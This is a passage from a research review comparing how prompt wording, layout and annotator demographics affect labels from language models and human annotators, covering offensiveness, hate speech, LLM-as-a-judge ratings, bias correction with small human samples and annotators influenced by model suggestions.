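| Hate speech | 2.70 | 5.13 |

The models' estimates varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. The human figures also include chance differences between the groups of annotators. If annotators' individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, removing these differences lowers the human figures to about 3.1 and 2.5.

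However, the result for offensive language depends heavily on one weak model. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share of offensive labels by 20 points, and no other model's by more than 6. The published effects for each model allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Batching and asking the questions together produce a spread of about 4.6 points across all seven models, close to the reported 4.63. Without Llama 3.1 8B the spread is about 2.6 points, which is smaller than people's. For hate speech, the same calculation gives 4.3 points with that model and 3.8 without it, so the models still vary more than people. (The calculation ignores interactions between the design choices, which probably explains why 4.3 falls short of the reported 5.13.)

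The human and model designs also differ in kind. Only models had to label six tweets in a single answer, and only human annotators had to go through all 3,000 tweets for one category and then again for the other. The ratios of 1.4 and 1.9 are specific to these designs, and another reasonable selection of designs could have produced different ratios.

When researchers estimate how much hate speech a collection contains, the choice of model affects the result at least as much as the design. Across combinations of model and design, the estimated share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8% on the same tweets. The margin of error for offensive language is ±1.5 points when it accounts only for the sampling of tweets. Including the variation between runs raises it to 1.6, the variation between designs to 11.1, and the variation between models to 12.8. Labelling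 more tweets under the same design would reduce only the sampling error.

### Asking two questions together

Asking about both categories together lowered people's share of offensive labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' by an average of 2.7. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a pretest with people can reveal a badly worded concept but cannot predict how a given model will react to a design.

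A plausible reason for the difference is that people could tick one box and move on, while the prompt told the models to write a label for each category every time. If so, the opposite effects come partly from different tasks and do not show that people and models react differently to the same task.

The order of the categories also differed between the human screen, which listed hate speech first, and the prompts behind the figure of 2.7, which asked about offensive language first. When the prompts asked about hate speech first, the models' average increase was only 1.1 points, and GPT-5.4's share fell by 2.2 points, as people's share also fell. People's reaction was also inconsistent between the two experiments that Kern and colleagues report.

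The conclusion about pretests still holds because the models reacted differently. When the question about offensive language came first, GPT-4o-mini's share of offensive labels rose by 6.8 points, while the shares for three other models barely changed. The same order lowered GPT-4o-mini's share of hate speech labels by 5.5 points but raised Mistral Large 3's by 11.7, and no human pretest result could have predicted both changes.

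Testing the model itself is cheap. Labelling all 3,000 tweets three times with GPT-5.4 cost $12.33 when each tweet had its own prompt and $3.09 in batches of six. The lower price is a good reason to use batches, and the money saved would pay for a comparison with single-tweet prompts.

### What a model's stated confidence can reveal

Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence is no substitute for trying several designs, so checking only the labels with low stated confidence would not replace this comparison. Their results support that conclusion, but also show that stated confidence is more useful than the paper suggests.

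One of their tests groups a model's labels by stated confidence and compares that confidence with how often the labels match another set of labels. The average gap was 5 to 6 percentage points when the other set came from the same model under another design, and 16 to 22 points when it came from an individual annotator. Stated confidence is therefore a better estimate of how often a model's labels will match its own under another design than of how often they will match a person's.

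A small average gap between a model's confidence and the share of labels it keeps does not show which labels are unstable. Suppose a model's confidence is 90% for every label, and 90% of its labels stay the same when the design changes. The gap is zero, but the confidence scores cannot identify the 10% of labels that will change.

A more direct test is how often a model's confidence was lower for a tweet whose label changed between designs than for one whose label stayed the same. Chance would give 50%. The rates ranged from 68% for Llama 3.1 8B on hate speech to 93% for GPT-5.4 on both tasks, so low confidence is evidently a useful sign, and for some models a very good one, that a label may change with the design.

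But asking for confidence also raised the average share of offensive labels by 2.3 points and lowered that of hate speech by 1.0. Presenting tweets in batches lowered average confidence in the offensiveness labels by 6.6 points, so a cut-off such as 85% would set aside different tweets under different designs. Even with a perfect list of unstable labels, a researcher would not know whether another design would change them to "offensive" or "not offensive", and so could not tell how the estimated share would change.

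### Rewording the instructions for judging chatbot answers

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave reworded instructions to both people and models. The tasks were to judge text written by chatbots, for example whether a reply is interesting or an answer is correct. For each task, they took an existing instruction and had a model write four paraphrases. One paraphrase changed "Is the response understandable?" to "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" Three annotators compared the instructions in pairs and rated how well they matched in the task they required, giving an average score of 76 out of 100.

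Ten freelancers rated 650 items under randomly assigned wordings, with at least three people per item. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, rated much larger collections at near-zero temperature.

| Who rated, and under what conditions | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| People, several wordings | 0.80 |
| Models, one wording repeated, temperature near 0 | 0.89 |
| Models, one wording repeated, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
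| Models, five wordings, temperature near 0 | 0.40 (0.24 in the text of the paper) |

The paper gives the average as 0.40 in its table of results but 0.24 in its text, and does not explain the discrepancy. Both figures are far below the human one. Repeating one instruction at a temperature of 0.7 changed the ratings about as much as rewording it did at zero. In the experiment on tweets, however, repeated runs at an even higher temperature agreed at 0.91. This difference may be partly because offensiveness and hate speech had only two labels each, while many of the chatbot tasks use scales of five or ten points.

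The human figure of 0.80 reflects differences in both the raters' judgement and the wording they had read, while the models' figure reflects almost only differences in wording. People should therefore have agreed less than the models, so their higher agreement suggests that the wording did not affect them much. But Subasic and colleagues do not report how well the freelancers agreed when they all saw the same wording, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. For comparison, they cite two older annotation projects in which rewording the guidelines lowered kappa by 0.09 and about 0.11.

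It is also unclear how well the tasks match. The models' average covers eight kinds of judgement, but the appendix labels only one set of instructions as belonging to the user study, and those instructions concern one kind: how much of a reference answer's information a reply conveys. The models' kappa on the most similar task was 0.39, so the gap between people and models would remain even if people had done only that task. The human coefficients are hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how they were normalised to a range from 0 to 1. If a kappa of 0 became 0.5, the reported 0.80 would be 0.60 on the usual scale.

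Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. For example, one instruction for comparing a reply with a reference describes only the two ends of the scale, while another describes all five points, with 3 meaning about half of the information. Li and colleagues counted added definitions like these among the changes that should matter.

The freelancers were probably more careful than typical online annotators, because Subasic and colleagues chose people with high success rates on earlier jobs. All five authors work for Upwork, a freelance marketplace with a commercial interest in showing that people are more dependable than models. An independent replication would therefore be useful, ideally with POPQUORN's questions and ordinary Prolific participants.

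Rewording the instructions had little effect on the overall correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings. On three datasets with public human scores, the correlations were 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original instructions and 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 with the best paraphrases. Correlations can stay similar even when a model's ratings under different wordings rarely agree. If a model rates four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 under one wording and 1, 2, 3 and 4 under another, every rating changes but the correlation with human ratings stays the same.

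### Whether the scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with known answers, using 12 prompt templates for each.

A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to check which option has the highest probability as the next piece of text, regardless of what the model writes. This can go wrong if the prompt asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", because the natural next word is "I" and the probabilities of the letters may mean little. For open questions, a program may compare the answer with the expected one word by word, so "fifty years" gets only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". In both cases, a new prompt template can lower a model's score even when the model can still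 answer correctly.

Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with a second model that marked each answer right or wrong. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

That is convincing evidence about average accuracy, but less convincing about individual answers. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six sets. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 52% to 88% of the questions, depending on the set, and for 73% overall. For the other quarter or so, at least one template changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Average accuracy can stay the same when as many answers improve as get worse. These figures don't count changes from one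 wrong answer to another.

The scoring argument is weak for tasks in which the model writes one of a few fixed labels. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, only one of 756,000 responses was unusable. In Braun's experiment, 99.4% of the answers to yes-or-no questions contained just "yes" or "no", and rewording still changed the answers considerably. A scoring program therefore had few unusual phrasings to misread. A more tolerant scoring method also could not count "offensive" and "not offensive" as the same label.

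Fixed labels can still cause scoring errors when the options change. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared questions that have right answers with survey questions about opinions and values. For each type of change, they calculated the share of prompt variants for which a model gave its most common answer.

| Change | Questions with right answers | Opinion questions |
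|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that the order of the options causes by far the most instability, but their consistency score of 0.485 is suspiciously low. A model gives its most common answer to a question at least as often as the right one, so this score cannot be lower than the model's average accuracy. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, models from the same four families answered 83% to 90% of one of the three sets correctly. For the average to be 0.485, the scores on the other two sets would have to be around 0.33 or lower, close to guessing among four options. Unless Kamal and colleagues tested much weaker versions of the models, it is more likely that the scoring compared option letters without checking which answers they stood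 for after reordering. If so, a model that correctly chose the same answer after it moved from A to C would have been counted as inconsistent.

The rows for layout and paraphrases do not have this problem, and they show that opinion questions are somewhat less stable. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) similarly found more variation between equivalent prompts when models had to interpret a text than when they could rely on factual knowledge. Taking a majority vote over several prompts made the labels easier to reproduce.

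Letters can also affect results in labelling tasks. *Safety-Flag* (2026) had models decide whether to flag content by choosing between two letters. On one set of ethics examples, OLMo-2-7B with the original prompt missed 80% of what it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. With the two letters swapped, these rates were 2% and 73%. With the instruction paraphrased, they were 50% and 6%. If the benchmark scores the probabilities of the letters, the objection by Hua and colleagues could explain part of these differences. If the model wrote the letters itself, its answers depended more on the letter or its position than on the content. Li and colleagues used whole words as labels, which avoids the effect of letters but not the effect of position.

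### Which results carry over

In all three direct comparisons, models' answers generally changed more than people's. The comparisons used different tasks, people and measures and had different weaknesses, so their agreement is reasonable evidence that wording and layout affect models more than people. The size of the difference is uncertain. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people's answers often shifted about half as much as models' after correction for chance. The ratio was similar for hate speech in the experiment on tweets, but for offensive language it depended on including one small model.

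Across the studies, the way a prompt presents the answers also tends to matter more than the choice of an ordinary synonym. Subasic and colleagues report a large effect of paraphrasing, which seems to be an exception, but some of their paraphrases also redefined the scale.

Larger models are usually more stable, though not always. Rupprecht and colleagues found this for survey questions, and the largest Llama model was the most stable in Li and colleagues' experiment. Among the models that labelled tweets, GPT-5.4's labels changed least between designs, but Mistral Large 3's changed more than Mistral Medium 3.5's. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

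Putting two questions together raised the share of texts labelled as hate speech for some models and lowered it for others. A researcher can expect a change of layout to affect the labels, but has to test the chosen model to find out in which direction.

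## Who the annotators are, and whose judgements the reference records

The experiments on wording and layout treat human labels as the judgements of people in general, but the labels come from particular annotators, and others might have labelled the same texts differently under the same instructions. If older and younger readers disagree about which comments are offensive, a model that judges as younger readers do will score higher against a mostly young panel than against an older one. How much this matters depends on how far groups differ and on whether models resemble some groups more than others.

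### Group differences in POPQUORN and EPIC

Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how ratings vary with each annotator trait when the text and the other traits stay the same. The table shows the differences implied by their coefficients, in points on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Asian rather than White | +0.10 | −0.06 |
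| Hispanic rather than White | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Women rather than men | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Non-binary people rather than men | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Aged 25–29 rather than 18–24 | −0.19 | +0.29 |
| Aged 60–64 rather than 18–24 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree rather than high school | −0.02 | −0.15 |

Black annotators tended to rate the same comments as more offensive, and the same emails as more polite, than White annotators did. Men and women hardly differed. People with a degree rated emails as less polite, but education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings. The youngest age group gave the lowest politeness ratings.

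These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. Suppose ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1. With a gap of 0.29, a randomly chosen Black annotator would find the comment more offensive than a randomly chosen White annotator 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap would account for about 1% of the variance in the two groups' ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hu and Collier in which annotators' traits consistently explained less than 10% of the variance in a range of labelling datasets. Knowing someone's age, race, gender and education therefore gives little idea of how that person will rate a given text.

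Some of the larger gaps are also based on very few people. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* used about a third of the offensiveness ratings, including 95 from Hispanic annotators and 124 from non-binary ones. Each person rated about 50 comments, so the full survey must have had about six Hispanic and seven non-binary annotators. The regression allows for differences between texts but not between individual annotators, so it treats 50 ratings from one person much as if they came from 50 people. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of half a point, the average of six people will typically be off by 0.2, so the figure of −0.30 for Hispanic annotators could easily be due to chance. The gap between Black and White annotators is better supported, because one group has about 30 people and the other 200.

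One group can also give higher ratings than another on average but lower ratings to a particular text. Annotators over 60 gave higher offensiveness ratings overall than the youngest group, but mainly the under-30s objected to the comment about women's studies. Orlikowski and colleagues note that group effects seem to be strongest when a text concerns the group, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic posts. Averaging over 1,500 mixed comments would dilute such effects.

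Frenda and colleagues report that perceptions of irony varied between generations and nationalities. EPIC is better suited to finding such differences than to measuring them precisely. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) reports 14,172 labels in the corpus, or about 2,800 per country, but each country's labels come from only about 15 people. If the share of texts labelled ironic has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people, the averages of two groups of 15 will typically differ by 5 or 6 points even when their countries do not differ.

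### Whether models match some groups better

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, on POPQUORN's two rating tasks. Most of the models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators.

Part of this gap, and possibly most of it, comes from the sizes of the groups. Sun and colleagues compared each model with each group's average rating, and an average of fewer ratings is noisier. A typical comment had six or seven ratings from White annotators, about one from a Black annotator and fewer than one from an Asian annotator. If the groups did not differ and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, a model that predicted the true mean exactly would still be off by 0.33 points on average when compared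 with the mean of six ratings, and by 0.80 when compared with a single rating.

A comparison without any language model shows the same pattern. Pei and Jurgens found that White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the old Ruddit scores, while Black and Asian annotators' averages correlated at only about 0.4. They inferred that White people had probably produced most of the Ruddit labels. But POPQUORN's alpha is low, at 0.29, and by the standard formula for the reliability of averages, a correlation of 0.66 with six or seven ratings per comment would fall to about 0.42 with one. The gap may therefore have little to do with the racial make-up of Ruddit's annotators.

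*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human labels from five datasets of offensive language and hate speech. On POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with White annotators' averages, 0.48 with Asian annotators' and 0.42 with Black annotators', and the figures for Ruddit were similar. The gap between White and Black annotators was the only group difference that held in all five datasets. White annotators also outnumbered Black annotators in all five, so the noisier averages of the smaller group would have produced a gap in the same direction each time. Group size cannot explain every result, though, because in one dataset GPT-4o mini matched Hispanic annotators, 7% of the total, slightly better than White annotators.

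Comparing models with individual labels avoids this problem. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* measured how far GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were from each annotator's. Both models were about 0.2 points farther from Black annotators than from White ones on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points farther on politeness. On offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age. On politeness, both models were farthest from people who had not finished high school, but that group probably had only three or four members. The study found no significant effect of gender, whereas Sun and colleagues found most models slightly closer to women on politeness in the same survey.

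Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on individual labels and found that the models matched Black annotators slightly less often than White annotators. At the models' overall match rate of about 60%, the difference was under 2 percentage points.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern. They tested three models, with three prompts each, on POPQUORN's two rating tasks and two datasets of toxic comments. The models matched White annotators more often on POPQUORN, but non-White annotators more often on one of the toxicity datasets. Even the largest difference was equivalent to matching one group 50% of the time and another 55%.

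Brown and colleagues and Alipour and colleagues found that disagreement among annotators predicts whether a model's label matches an annotator's far better than demographic traits do. In the regression by Alipour and colleagues, traits and the choice of dataset gave a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall match rate. Adding the difficulty of the text and several facts about each annotator's labels raised it to 0.213. Brown and colleagues found that the choice of model also mattered, as did the prompt to a smaller extent, but no model was consistently the closest to people.

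Disagreement matters partly because no single label can match annotators who contradict one another. The other factors that Alipour and colleagues added are also closely related to the result they were predicting. One measures how close an annotator's label is to the average of their own group, and someone whose label is far from everyone else's will usually differ from the model too. These factors explain why matches are rarer on disputed texts, but not which annotators a model matches when they disagree. They also did not explain the racial gap, since adding them widened the difference between White and Black annotators from about 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points.

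Brown and colleagues may also have hidden some differences by combining all non-White annotators into one group. In POPQUORN, Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than White annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated them as less offensive, so these differences could partly cancel out in a combined group. There is fairly good evidence that models' ratings on POPQUORN are somewhat farther from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings. Most of the other reported differences depend on the dataset or on a few people.

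### Telling a model to answer as someone else

If a model's usual labels suit some groups better than others, naming a group in the prompt may not correct this. Sun and colleagues tried questions such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Naming the group brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black annotators' offensiveness ratings but made no difference to GPT-4. It moved both models farther from Black annotators' politeness ratings. GPT-3.5 and another family of models also refused to answer relatively often, particularly when asked for Black people's views on offensive text.

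*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* gave the models fuller profiles that stated a person's gender, race, age, occupation and education. This moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness, and Claude's by 0.16 and 0.21. As a control, other prompts stated the person's height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoyed. These irrelevant details also moved the ratings substantially, in some cases more than the demographic profiles did.

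The paper still concludes that demographic profiles systematically affect the ratings, because the size of the shift varied with some of the stated traits. For example, Claude's politeness ratings shifted by 0.16 points when the profile described someone aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 when it described someone over 65. But these figures measure the distance from the model's usual answer, so they do not show whether the ratings shifted towards those of real people over 65. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so some of the shifts may be ordinary variation between runs.

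Newer models still don't reliably estimate groups' ratings when given annotators' profiles. Mehrotra and colleagues found that giving Claude Haiku 4.5 each annotator's profile raised its average error in estimating groups' offensiveness ratings from 29 to 48 percentage points. Giving it a few labelled examples instead lowered the error to 5 points.

Models may need training on how different groups answer. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B on 147,648 labels from 2,614 people across five tasks, including the two from POPQUORN. Some versions were given only the text, others the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and others the text and an arbitrary number identifying the annotator.

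On new texts labelled by annotators who were in the training data, the annotators' traits improved the model's predictions a little, and their identifying numbers improved them much more. Adding the traits to the numbers brought no further improvement. For annotators who were not in the training data, neither made a noticeable difference.

The traits helped with familiar annotators mostly because they let the model learn how particular people answer. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, rather than from those who shared a common one. If a survey has only one Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does. A larger model might find group patterns that this one missed, but there is not much to find if traits explain so little of the variation in human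 labels.

The versions with identifying numbers, which learned from individual annotators, also came closer to the human label distributions on texts where annotators disagreed. In a survey like EPIC, a person's earlier labels predict their next answer better than their nationality or age does.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Mehrotra and colleagues aim to estimate a group's average judgement, such as how offensive people over 50 find the comments in a collection, without asking the group about every comment. They use human ratings to estimate a model's error for each group and then correct for it, rather than relying on the model to imitate the group.

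The model first labels all the texts. The researcher then collects ratings from randomly selected people (in the experiments, 100 of the 200 ratings budgeted). A second program uses these ratings and the annotators' traits, but not the texts, to learn which kinds of annotator the model predicts badly. The researcher collects the remaining ratings in three rounds, giving a higher chance of selection to people for whom the program predicts large errors, and retrains the program after each round.

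The last step combines the two kinds of label. For each group, the estimate is

θ = H + λ(M_rest − M_sample)

where H is the average human rating in the sample, M_sample is the model's average for the same items, and M_rest is its average for the items without human ratings. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model, and the method chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. When λ is 0, the estimate is simply the human average.

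Suppose people over 50 give the sampled comments an average rating of 1.7. The model's average is 2.5 for the same comments and 2.4 for the rest. With λ at 1, the estimate is 1.7 + (2.4 − 2.5), or 1.6. The model's ratings are too high, but the correction uses only the difference between its two averages, so a constant error cancels out.

The averages also have to correct for the uneven selection. A rating with a one in two chance of entering the sample counts twice, and one with a one in ten chance counts ten times. Without these weights, the people who were deliberately over-sampled would have too much influence.

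Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ratings from each of POPQUORN's two rating tasks. They hid most of the ratings, applied the method, and checked whether its 95% confidence intervals contained the average of all the human ratings in each group. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, averaged over three age groups and 20 trials, with errors in percentage points.

| Method | Offensiveness: intervals containing the human average | Offensiveness: error | Politeness: intervals containing the human average | Politeness: error |
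|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no examples | 11.7% | 20.1 | 88.3% | 7.5 |
| Model alone, a few examples | 53.3% | 14.2 | 91.7% | 7.5 |
| Model alone, annotator's profile | 13.3% | 19.7 | 93.3% | 7.0 |
| Correction, random sampling | 95.0% | 3.9 | 95.0% | 6.4 |
| Correction, weighted sampling | 95.0% | 6.0 | 93.3% | 7.1 |

Without examples or a correction, only 7 of the 60 intervals for offensiveness contained the human average. The correction fixed this for offensiveness but made little difference for politeness, where the model was already fairly close to the human average.

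The share of intervals that contain the human average depends on the width of the intervals as well as the model's accuracy. Labelling more texts narrows the intervals but doesn't remove bias, so a model whose ratings are always a little too high will miss the human average more often as it labels more texts. In a separate evaluation that covered all the demographic groups, GPT-5.2's politeness intervals contained the human average only 36% of the time, although its average error was slightly smaller than in the table.

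GPT-5.2 was also not the most accurate model in that evaluation. When the models were given no examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 8 percentage points on offensiveness, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2 and 67 for Mistral Large 3. The paper reports a human base rate of 32%, so Mistral must have labelled nearly every comment offensive. The percentages suggest that the researchers converted the five-point ratings into a yes-or-no label. If a rating of 2 counted as offensive, a model that answered 2 whenever people answered 1 would have a very large error, even though its ratings were only one point off.

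Most of the benefit came from having any random human sample. Concentrating the sample on poorly predicted groups increased the average error on both tasks compared with random sampling. It reduced the error for people over 50, the group the model predicted worst, but only from 5.6 to 5.2 points for offensiveness and from 13.6 to 11.2 for politeness. Mehrotra and colleagues present this weighted sampling as a way to improve estimates for such groups, not as a better method overall. Their main comparison omits the simplest alternative, averaging the 200 human ratings without using the model, so it does not show how much the model's labels contributed.

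The results for people over 50 need particular caution. Under random sampling, they supplied only 9 of every 200 politeness ratings, which implies about 46 of the 1,000 ratings used. Each annotator rated 50 emails, so all 46 could have come from one person. In the much larger sample of POPQUORN that *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* used, people of that age supplied 44% of the politeness ratings. The experiment shows how well the method recovers the average of those 46 ratings, but it is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.2 represents people over 50.

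Weighted sampling can help only if the model predicts some groups' labels less accurately than others'. Mehrotra and colleagues checked this with another model, gpt-oss-120b, on English irony labels from MultiPICo and on hate speech labels for tweets about Brexit. Its error rates did not differ significantly between groups, so they saw no reason to use weighted sampling for these tasks. With 1,000 labels per dataset, they could have missed modest differences, but the check takes little effort because it needs only the first random sample.

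The method assumes that each group's human average is the correct answer. This is reasonable if the researcher wants to know how offensive a group finds a set of comments. But if a change in wording or layout shifted the group's answers, the corrected estimate would shift too, and the confidence interval does not account for this.

### Annotators who see a model's answer

A correction of this kind works only if the people in the sample give their own answers. Many labelling projects now show annotators a model's suggestion and ask them to check it, which is faster in theory and keeps a human in charge. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations.

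The main task was to mark which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. One group of annotators worked alone. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a plain list, one as a list described as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it.

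| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F-score against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B's F-score against the majority | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The last column for Llama comes from annotators who saw Llama's suggestions instead of GPT-4's. Each model's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the human labels.

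Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may have slowed them down. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as before, so they had apparently not stopped paying attention altogether.

The suggestions may have improved some labels by reminding annotators of themes they had overlooked, which is easy to do with 20 to consider. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent correct answers, so they could not separate helpful reminders from undue influence. But a score of 0.79 would be misleading in either case, because the model had helped produce the labels used to test it. High agreement between annotators would also be misleading, since they had all seen the same suggestions.

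GPT-4's influence on the annotators also changed what a social scientist would have concluded about the conversations. Annotators working alone found 4 excerpts that mentioned basing a vaccine decision on data, which made it the least common personal motive. Annotators shown GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list found 19, which tied it for second most common.

Identifying themes in a conversation is more complicated than rating an email's politeness, and people may rely on suggestions less when they have an immediate reaction of their own, such as feeling insulted by a comment. The experiment also used crowd workers, and specialists might reject more suggestions. Still, a researcher testing a model on any of these tasks has good reason to hide its labels from the annotators.

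Annotators can also consult a model without telling the researcher. Alipour and colleagues cite a 2023 study as evidence that paid annotators already used language models to speed up their work. This would raise a model's measured agreement with people in much the same way as open suggestions do. If a model matches 60% of the labels people choose themselves, and one annotator in five copies its answers, the model will match 68% of the collected labels. Those labels will also vary less than people's opinions do.

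The usual safeguards on paid platforms are poorly suited to detecting annotators who use chatbots. Someone with a high approval rate may still have used one, since the rate shows only that earlier clients accepted the work. Attention checks like EPIC's catch people who are not reading, but a chatbot could pass them easily. Researchers can look for signs of machine-written prose in written answers, but not in a click on "ironic" or "very offensive".

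Researchers can look for annotators whose labels match one popular model's much more closely than they match other people's. A close match is only grounds for suspecting that an annotator used the model. Some people will honestly agree with it, and removing everyone who does would bias the reference against it. A safer check would be to have some of the texts labelled again in a supervised room, under the same instructions, and see whether the model's agreement with people falls.

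The risk that participants copied answers from a chatbot depends on when the survey took place. The emotion labels in crowd-enVENT date from 2021, before chatbots were in common use, but Li and colleagues published their survey of reworded instructions in 2025. If some of their participants did copy answers, some of the reactions recorded as human came from a model. That would probably make people and models look more alike than they are, unless the chatbot was much less sensitive to wording than the five models in the experiment.
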